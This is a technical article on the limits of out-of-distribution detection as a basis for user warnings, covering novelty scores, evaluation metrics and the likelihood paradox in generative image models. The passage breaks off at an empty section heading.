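# Limits of out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for user warnings

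## How a system decides that an input is unfamiliar and warns the user

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods identify inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine learning model. Developers can use the result internally, for example to discard bad data, or show users a warning. These methods are needed because a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels, will normally assign one of those labels to any input, even an unfamiliar one.

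In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), Park, Awadalla and colleagues trained a neural network to sort magnified skin photographs into seven kinds of lesion, including melanoma. It correctly labelled 92% of photographs from the collection that supplied its training data. When given frontal photographs of the faces of 102 adults, it labelled every one a vascular lesion.

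Without a detector, the app gives a diagnosis even when a user uploads a selfie by mistake. With one, the network still turns the picture into internal numbers and then into a label, but the detector also uses some of those numbers to compute a novelty score, which rises as the picture looks less like the training data. When the score passes a threshold that the developers fixed beforehand, the app raises a flag. The app's design determines what the user then sees. Park and colleagues rescaled the score to run from 0 (least familiar) to 100 and displayed it beside the diagnosis as a "confidence score", with the scale set so that most of the familiar pictures score 90 or above. Alternatively, the system can abstain, which means that it withholds its answer and notifies the user that it has done so. Either way, the user still has to choose whether to retake the photograph, believe the diagnosis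 or see a doctor.

For the warning to do this user any good, three links have to hold:

1. The detector gives unfamiliar pictures higher scores than familiar ones.
2. Unfamiliar pictures are the ones the classifier tends to get wrong. A flag on a correct diagnosis only gives the user a reason to doubt it.
3. People decide better with the flag than without it. A warned user should stop following wrong answers, a habit that researchers call over-reliance, and should not start ignoring right ones.

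Any of these can fail while the other two hold. A flawless detector does nothing for someone who taps past its message.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the population of inputs from which a model's training examples came. For the skin app, this is magnified pictures of seven kinds of lesion, taken with particular devices from particular groups of patients. An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from that population and OOD if it comes from another.

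The other population can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift the input looks different but one of the model's labels is still correct, as when someone photographs a melanoma with a new camera. Under semantic shift the input belongs to a class for which the model has no label, such as a face, or a skin disease outside the seven. Every answer the model can give is then wrong. Covariate shift is less drastic. When Park and colleagues ran their network on an older collection of lesion photographs, its accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, so most answers were still right. (The older collection's labels only separate malignant from benign, which is if anything an easier task, so the fall may understate the damage.)

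Researchers disagree about whether OOD detection should cover both kinds of shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, limits the term to semantic shift and treats a covariate-shifted picture as familiar, arguing that the classifier should be able to handle it. Park and colleagues count both. Under the narrower definition, a detector that doesn't flag pictures from the new camera is working as intended, even if the camera's owner gets a wrong answer one time in four. Anyone using benchmark results to judge how well a system will warn users therefore has to check which definition the benchmark used.

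Unfamiliar inputs also vary in how much they resemble the training data. Far-OOD inputs, such as faces, cars or frogs, look nothing like it. Near-OOD inputs resemble it closely, and they are common in dermatology. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that covers 26 common skin conditions, which account for around 80% of the cases in its teledermatology data. The remaining cases are spread across hundreds of rarer conditions, each too infrequent to learn from and some appearing only once. Photographs of these rarer conditions resemble those of common ones because they involve much the same cameras, lighting and skin.

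Far-OOD inputs are easier to detect, particularly in hospitals. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that medical devices take pictures under standard conditions, so telling photographs of the retina from other images may be fairly straightforward. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a similar check in a brain-tumour classifier, but the test set consisted of 50 brain scans and 50 items such as X-rays and ordinary photographs. The paper lists brain CT and corrupted MRI slices among the harder cases still to be tested.

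An outlier is an input that stands apart from the rest of a dataset. It may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. An exceptionally large mole photographed at the same clinics and with the same cameras as the training images would be an outlier even though the distribution had not shifted.

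### Three families of novelty score

Many detectors are added to a trained classifier and compute a score from numbers it already produces. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 of these detectors. Most detectors of this type use either the classifier's outputs or its internal features. A third family uses a separate model of the inputs.

The simplest uses the outputs. A classifier's last layer assigns each label $k$ a number $z_k$, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

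$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax confidence is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label. Suppose a skin app with three labels produces logits of 4 for melanoma, 1 for an ordinary mole and 0 for a vascular lesion. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so melanoma gets 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. The system treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar, so the novelty score is one minus the confidence, here 0.06.

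*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score and showed that a classifier's confidence is misleading on its own but still useful for ranking inputs. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it tended to be even more confident on digits it classified correctly. In about nine out of ten random pairings of such a digit with a noise image, the digit had the higher confidence.

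Softmax also throws something away. Add 6 to each of the three logits above, making them 10, 7 and 6, and the confidence is still 0.94, because every exponential grows by the same factor and the factor cancels. Only the gaps between logits count. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that the overall size of the logits carries information about familiarity, and they keep it with the energy score:

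$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

This form sets the method's one adjustable constant, the temperature, to 1. The first set of logits has an energy of −4.07 and the second −10.07. Higher energy means the input is less familiar, because ordinary training lowers the energy of the training examples. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of animals and vehicles. It gave nearly the same confidence to a familiar picture (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

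The second family goes one step further back in the network. Just before the logits, a classifier represents each input as a list of several hundred numbers, its features, written $f(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class $c$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary around those averages. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to the nearest class average:

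$$D(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance in the middle makes this score different from straight-line distance. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a picture 2 units from the class average along the first scores 2²/4 = 1, while a picture 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. The second score is higher because familiar pictures hardly vary in that direction, so a gap of 2 is very unusual.

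Lee and colleagues justify using one covariance for all classes by its mathematical connection to softmax. If the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and all classes share the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. A network with a softmax output might therefore have features of roughly that shape. This is only a plausible assumption, and how well it fits depends on the data.

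The third family of methods scores novelty without using the classifier. A generative model learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the inputs, and the density it gives to a particular input is that input's likelihood. The novelty score is the negative logarithm, $-\log p(x)$, so inputs with low likelihood score high. (A density is not a probability and can exceed 1, but this doesn't affect how inputs are ranked.) *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to refuse to answer when the density is low, which is that the classifier probably had too few examples from that region to be reliable there. In principle this is the most direct approach, since it models the training distribution itself. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), calls it the best possible method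 in theory but adds that estimating a density is itself a hard problem. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that such models can give higher likelihood to images quite unlike their training data than to the training data itself.

### From a score to a flag

The system warns the user when an input's score exceeds a threshold. Developers can rarely collect examples of everything that users might upload, so they usually set the threshold using only familiar data, at a value that 95% of familiar inputs stay below. As a result, 50 of every 1,000 familiar inputs raise a false alarm. A better detector, with its threshold set the same way, catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises just as many false alarms. Increasing the threshold so that 99% of familiar inputs stay below it would cut the false alarms to 10, but the system would also miss more unfamiliar inputs.

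The standard measure of missed detections is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass unflagged when 95% of familiar inputs pass. FPR stands for "false positive rate". A missed unfamiliar input counts as a false positive because the convention treats "familiar" as the positive result.

Roy and colleagues tested detectors on 65 rare skin conditions that they had kept out of training. They measured FPR95, the share of rare cases a detector misses when it is set to flag 5% of common ones. It was 81% with softmax confidence as the score and 90% with Mahalanobis distance. Using their figure of one rare case in five, 1,250 patients would include 1,000 with a common condition and 250 with a rare one. The softmax detector would flag 50 of the first group and about 47 of the second. Just over 200 patients would receive a diagnosis with no warning, even though their disease is not on the system's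 list, and a flagged patient would be slightly more likely to have a common condition than a rare one. Roy and colleagues' own best system, which also learns from examples of other rare conditions, lowers FPR95 to 61%.

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), involves no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three familiar pictures score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

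AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but a user's system runs at a single threshold, where detectors with similar AUROCs can perform quite differently. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, Liu and colleagues' energy score had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.91 for softmax confidence. At the threshold used for FPR95, however, the energy score missed 33% of the unfamiliar images and softmax confidence missed 51%.

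No family of methods performs best on every dataset. Lee and colleagues tested a classifier of animals and vehicles on pictures of house numbers, with the threshold again set to pass 95% of familiar pictures. Softmax confidence flagged 32% of the house numbers and Mahalanobis distance flagged 55%, which rose to 96% when they also made a small adjustment to each input and used features from several layers of the network. On Roy and colleagues' rare skin conditions, softmax confidence did better than Mahalanobis distance. They suspect that some of their 26 common conditions had too few cases to estimate the averages and covariance reliably. The usual benchmarks don't have this problem because every class has plenty of examples.

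### The case for warning users

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. He identified novel input as an important potential source of error, proposed a way to measure novelty, and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the rule of rejecting low-density inputs to this work.

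Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the modern version of the argument when they introduced the softmax baseline. They wrote that classifiers "often fail silently", giving wrong answers with high confidence and no warning to the user. Their example is a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses when it should flag difficult cases for a person to review. They use the same score for two tasks, detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting whether an answer is wrong for any reason (failure detection), although a model can still be right about an unfamiliar input.

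Later proponents are more specific about what should happen after a system flags an input. Roy and colleagues want the flag to trigger safeguards, such as having the model abstain and pass the case to a clinician. Park and colleagues focus on people using a phone at home, who have no training in taking clinical pictures and may use bad light, poor framing or a camera unlike those used for the training data. They expect the warnings to teach these users which pictures the app can handle. They also think the warnings can help developers. If the app keeps rejecting good photographs from people with dark skin, for example, that suggests a gap in the training data that developers should fix.

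The same reasoning now applies to chatbots. The Alan Turing Institute's guidance page *Out-of-Domain Detection* gives the example of a diabetes assistant that recognises and deflects questions about other illnesses. It recommends telling users when a query is out of scope rather than silently giving a poor answer. It also acknowledges that such a detector may reject legitimate questions near the edge of what the system can do.

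## Generative models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely than their training data

A detector based on likelihood works only if its generative model assigns higher likelihood to inputs like its training data than to other inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by training models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and computing the likelihood of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers taken from street photographs. The models gave the house numbers higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images, even though the two collections look very different.

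### The house-number experiment

The experiment used three kinds of model, which compute a density in different ways. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities together. A variational autoencoder (VAE) squeezes an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, and it gives only an approximate likelihood. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an equally long list of numbers. Training adjusts $f$ so that these lists follow a simple distribution with density $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then exact:

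$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term, known as the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around the image.

Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihood in bits per dimension. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. The figure is also roughly the number of bits per value that a file compressor built on the model would need, so images with low figures are easy to compress.

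| Images scored by a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs used in training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs kept out of training | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles needed 1.075 fewer bits per dimension to encode house numbers than to encode new photographs of the kind it was trained on. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gives a typical house number roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph. A few outliers can't explain this, because the whole histogram of likelihoods is higher for SVHN, the house-number dataset. A Glow model trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, and the model trained on animals and vehicles came within a third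 of a bit per dimension of that with no house numbers in its training data.

The same result appeared with PixelCNN and the VAE, and with other pairs of collections. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, scored 2.958 on new clothing pictures and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A model trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) rated house numbers as more likely than faces. A model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, rated house numbers as much more likely than ImageNet pictures, and CIFAR-10 pictures as slightly more likely.

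The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A model trained on house numbers rates CIFAR-10 photographs as less likely than its training data, and a model trained on handwritten digits does the same with images of clothes. Detection by likelihood requires this ordering, so a developer who tested only these pairs would conclude that the detector worked.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, but this left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, since house numbers had higher likelihoods than photographs throughout. House numbers still had higher likelihoods when they rebuilt Glow so that its volume term was the same for every image. That term had seemed to be the cause because, in the original model, the other term was slightly lower for house numbers than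 for photographs, and the volume term more than made up the difference.

### How almost impossible inputs can have the highest density

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with very high density can contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. In high-dimensional spaces, this happens at the centre of ordinary distributions.

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre, but samples almost never fall near there. The log density of a point $x$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$ plus a constant. The squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is a sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so for a typical sample it is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Practically every sample therefore lies in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre. At the centre the squared length is 0, so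 the log density is about 1,536 nats higher than on the shell (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

If unfamiliar data have the same centre but half the standard deviation, their squared length averages 3,072/4 = 768, so their log density averages (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats more than that of familiar data. The log density of familiar data has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. The model therefore rates almost every unfamiliar point as more likely than almost every familiar one, even though it fits the familiar data perfectly.

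*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a Gaussian centred on an entirely grey image. The grey image has the highest likelihood, but samples from the Gaussian never look grey. They fall in a region that information theorists call the typical set. Low-contrast images resemble the unfamiliar data in this example, because their pixel values stay close to a middle grey. Similarly, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers, but sampling from it never produces anything like them.

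Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so this calculation shows only that such a result is possible. Researchers still disagree about what causes it with real images.

### Contrast, texture and complexity

The first explanation came from Nalisnick and colleagues themselves and is close to the Gaussian example. They approximated the log density by a second-order expansion, that is, by its slope and curvature around one point $x_0$. If the unfamiliar data and the training data share $x_0$ as their average image, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is roughly

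$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{q}-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

Here $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ record how much the unfamiliar and the training images vary. Near a peak the log density has negative curvature, so unfamiliar images that vary less get higher likelihoods. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar averages, and SVHN varies less in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first). For the version of Glow with a constant volume term, the expression therefore gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever values the weights take in training, which also explains why the ensemble didn't help. This account led to the correct prediction that greying an image, which moves its pixels towards the middle value, raises its likelihood.

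A later experiment counts heavily against variance as the main cause. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added random noise to the house numbers, shifting pixels by one or two grey levels out of 255. The pixel variance barely changed, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and stayed far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The expansion predicts almost no change, but the ranking reversed completely, and the model rated the noisy house numbers as less likely than the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues had called their approximation crude, and its firmest result covers only the constant-volume model, whereas Lu and colleagues used an ordinary Glow. In that model, the volume term ranked CIFAR-10 images almost exactly as the full likelihood did.

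Another explanation is that the models mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is much the same in any image. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected as much. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested it by building a restricted PixelCNN that predicts each pixel from just 24 neighbours, a patch too small to contain a recognisable object. Pictures generated by this local model have plausible texture and no subject. They compared it with a full PixelCNN, both trained on CIFAR-10:

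| Test images | Full model (bits per dimension) | Local model (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

Everything the full model learned beyond those 24 neighbours, including anything about animals and vehicles, improves its likelihood by 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and not at all on SVHN. The house numbers in SVHN have a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images by about one bit per dimension. In a detector that combines everything into one likelihood, texture therefore outweighs information about objects, and texture is easy to predict in images with large smooth areas.

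This suggests that image complexity explains the result, and ordinary file compression supports this. According to the same paper, FLIF, a general-purpose image format not trained on either collection, needs 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN. The gap is as large as the one in Glow's likelihoods.

Lu and colleagues found the same ordering inside a single collection. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test photographs by likelihood using several unrelated kinds of model, and the smooth, plain photographs came first and the cluttered ones last. They compared these orders with the order by compressed JPEG file size, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, and 0.76 for a diffusion model. The exception was a network called DINOv2, which followed the pattern on larger photographs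 but not on CIFAR-10. They suspect that enlarging such small pictures to fit its input size affected the result.

Lu and colleagues then trained new models on a single photograph, the most complex one in the training set, so the models had no simple image to learn from. Glow still ranked the test photographs in nearly the usual order, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89. For iGPT, which predicts images in the way language models predict text, the correlation was at least 0.94. PixelCNN++ lost the ordering (0.13) and instead gave higher likelihoods to images with colours and textures like those of its one training example. For the other two, likelihood evidently depends much more on an image's complexity than on its similarity to the training data, though Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why.

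Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a reason why complexity should matter even for a well-fitted model. The average log-likelihood that a model $P_\theta$ gives to data from any source $Q$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}[Q]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits the source, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy $\mathbb{H}[Q]$ measures how spread out the source is, regardless of the model. In the Gaussian example, the unfamiliar data have a divergence of 977 nats, but their entropy is 2,129 nats lower than that of the familiar data. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the 1,152 nats found earlier. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often individual comparisons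 go wrong. In this example, their bound implies that the model rates an unfamiliar point as more likely than a familiar one at least 99.8% of the time.

They did not measure the entropy of real image collections, which is very hard to do. The best experimental support for the entropy explanation comes from Kim and Yoon (2026), *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. When they gradually added more noise to images of house numbers, which raises the images' entropy, the AUROC of a Glow detector rose from very low values to almost 1. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues saw, but it can't separate entropy from the other explanations, because noise also breaks up smooth texture and makes files harder to compress. Texture, complexity and entropy may well describe the same cause.

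### Whether a perfect model would do better

If the models are not good enough yet, progress in generative modelling should eventually fix the detector. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the high likelihoods to errors in estimating the density. This argument has some force, because if no CIFAR-10 photograph could ever be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. The divergence in the formula above would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset it. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem, since experiments do not show this result.

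Others doubt that the two kinds of image are so cleanly separate. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs would make their density positive everywhere, including on images of house numbers. This rebuts the claim that the density there must be zero, but it doesn't show that the density would be high. With so little noise, it would presumably be tiny. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a test that generalises the idea of the typical set works well in the usual experiments, and concludes that the failure of plain likelihood isn't clear evidence that a model is badly fitted.

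Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) provide direct evidence that the form of the model matters. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, they note that a flow has to map a single Gaussian onto data that often form separate clusters, which leaves density in the gaps between them. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters, points in the gap had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of the training data. Replacing the single Gaussian with two lowered the average in the gap to −40.11. The same change greatly lowered the likelihood of handwritten digits under models trained on images of trousers and trainers. But gaps between clusters don't fully explain the problem, because a model trained on trousers alone still gave the digits high likelihood. The method also has a practical limit. Someone must first sort the training data into groups, and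 the experiments used small subsets because a full dataset would require many groups.

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument, which applies even to a model with no errors, is that density depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a sensor reading $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. Recording $y = x^2$ instead keeps the same information, but the density of $y$ is $1/(2x)$. A reading of 0.1 then has a density of 5, nine times the 0.56 of a reading of 0.9, although both had a density of 1 on the original scale.

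Density rises where a change of scale pushes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable invertible transformation can rank the points by density in almost any order. It can even swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, unchanged. This also applies to images, because their pixel values depend on the camera's sensor and on later processing, and nobody chooses these with density in mind.

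They illustrate the problem with a picture made of individually generated pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours as the white ones, so both groups have the same density, about 0.001. Flagging low densities would pick out only the dark grey pixels, which a viewer can hardly see. The example proves that even a perfect model doesn't guarantee that low density will identify anomalies, but it can't by itself explain what Nalisnick and colleagues found, because it doesn't prove that pixel values are a bad scale for telling photographs from house numbers.

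Li and colleagues, who mainly criticise detectors built on classifiers, argue that generative models also have limits and that a better density model can even be a worse detector. For example, suppose a working sensor's readings follow a standard Gaussian, and a broken sensor always reports 0. A perfect model of the working sensor has its highest density at 0, so it ranks every broken reading as less novel than every working one, and its AUROC is 0. Suppose a poor model instead has two humps, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its density is 0.11 at 0 and 0.40 at the humps. About 93% of working readings fall where this model's density is above 0.11, so its AUROC is 0.93.

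The density measures how concentrated the training data are around a point. The probability that the point came from another source also depends on how often other sources produce such points, and the model has no data about those sources.

### Repairs

The typicality test stays closest to the original idea. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction, so that a suspiciously high value also counts as a warning sign. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test compares their average negative log-likelihood with the average over the training data:

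$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat{\mathbb{H}}\right| > \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$ is the training average. The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from repeatedly drawing batches of familiar data and seeing how far their averages stray.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of pairs. This is a serious weakness for user warnings, because a user typically uploads one picture. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has more categories, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same spread of likelihoods as faces, so no likelihood threshold can separate them. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that this can happen when a poor fit and low entropy cancel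 out, leaving an ordinary likelihood.

Likelihood-ratio methods compare the model's density $p(x)$ with the density $r(x)$ of a second, more general model of images, and flag an input when $\log p(x) - \log r(x)$ is low. A simple image scores well under both models, so its simplicity no longer gives it an advantage. In the formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, the entropy term appears in both averages and cancels in the subtraction. Le Lan and Dinh add that the ratio doesn't depend on how the data are recorded, since a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

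The second model can take several forms. One version trains it on randomly altered copies of the training images. The complexity correction uses a file format such as FLIF in its place and treats the compressed size as a negative log-likelihood. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh use their local model, so that what remains after the comparison is the information from outside the small patch. They set their results beside figures from earlier papers, all for models trained on CIFAR-10:

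| Novelty score | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone (PixelCNN) | 0.113 | 0.602 |
| Ratio to a model of altered images | 0.912 | not reported |
| Complexity correction (Glow and FLIF) | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| Complexity correction (PixelCNN and FLIF) | 0.929 | 0.535 |
| Ratio to a local model (PixelCNN) | 0.969 | 0.949 |

The improvement on house numbers is large. The faces are a useful check because they aren't simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, and on them correcting PixelCNN for complexity lowers its AUROC. The file format matters too. On house numbers, similar corrections using PNG reached only 0.754 with Glow and 0.823 with PixelCNN. The local-model ratio did well on both collections. However, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out comparisons such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 because the categories overlap, so their results provide little evidence about detecting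 unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data.

Another method in their comparison combines the likelihoods of several models into a statistic called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. It had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on house numbers, but only 0.766 when the training data were clothes and the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance when they tried it for their typicality paper.

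Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on altered images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones fail on certain datasets. This is to be expected, since altered training images are a guess about which unfamiliar images the model will meet. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that some such guess is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method and object to calling it a fix. On that view, developers state their assumption by choosing the second model in the ratio, and the detector will be about as good as that assumption.

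Work from 2026 has not removed the underlying problem. Lu and colleagues applied a JPEG-based complexity correction to Glow and found that the corrected scores still ranked CIFAR-10 photographs from simple to complex, with a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG complexity. A correction can put images of house numbers on the right side of a threshold and still leave simpler images with higher scores.

Kim and Yoon developed their noise experiment into a method for correcting the ranking. A detector can't add noise only to the unfamiliar images, because it hasn't yet identified them. The method therefore runs each image through a separate network, trained on a large general collection of photographs, and compares the resulting features with stored features of the training images. The less similar the image is to its closest match, the more noise the method adds before Glow computes the likelihood.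 This restored the expected ranking across ten pairs of collections.

The method worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version, the flow's likelihood can reflect only how much noise the method added, so all the information about familiarity comes from the feature comparison. The repair therefore amounts to a feature-based detector with a generative model attached, and a developer could presumably use the similarity score directly.

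The problem also occurs with speech. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a flow built for speech synthesis gives high likelihood to out-of-distribution sounds. They detected mispronounced speech sounds better by measuring how the flow moves a sound from noise to speech, step by step, than by using the likelihood the flow assigned.

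### What a user would see

Suppose an app uses plain likelihood from a model trained on CIFAR-10 and warns about any picture less likely than 95% of familiar ones. A user who uploads a photograph of a house number gets an answer, perhaps "truck", and no warning. The detector's AUROC of 0.113 means that a house number has a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 picture of an animal or vehicle in about 89% of comparisons. A photograph taken with a thumb over the lens would probably have an even higher likelihood, since a uniform grey image has the highest likelihood of any image in the experiment. The app would warn about television static, which few people upload.

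Most of the warnings that do appear go to users who don't need them. The familiar pictures with the lowest likelihood are the cluttered ones, so the 5% of false alarms fall on users who have photographed a real dog in front of a busy background. Making the detector more sensitive warns more of these users long before it flags most of the house numbers. If the app also displays likelihood as a familiarity score, the blank frame gets the highest score. Nalisnick and colleagues advised caution about putting such models into "unprotected user-facing systems" because the pictures that have least to do with the training data can pass most easily.

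## Image classifiers that miss unfamiliar objects resembling familiar ones

Detectors that take their score from a classifier don't depend on pixel density, so smooth, simple pictures don't cause the errors they cause in generative models. But these detectors can miss unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of test pictures correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs and used Mahalanobis distance as the novelty score, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

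This happens because the network is trained only to tell three classes apart, and fur or a pair of ears is enough to separate a cat from an airplane or a truck. Dogs also have fur and ears. Learning features that separate dogs from cats, such as muzzle length, would not reduce the training error, so training does not lead the network to learn them. When Li and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats.

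An unfamiliar object can resemble a familiar one in the features a classifier uses, though a person may not see the resemblance. In another test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. The dogs apparently had enough of the features the network had learned to associate with trucks.

Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure the wrong things. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and an output-based score measures whether the network is uncertain which of its labels to choose. Neither score always shows whether the input came from a different population, which is what the developer wants to know.

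### Separating two causes of error

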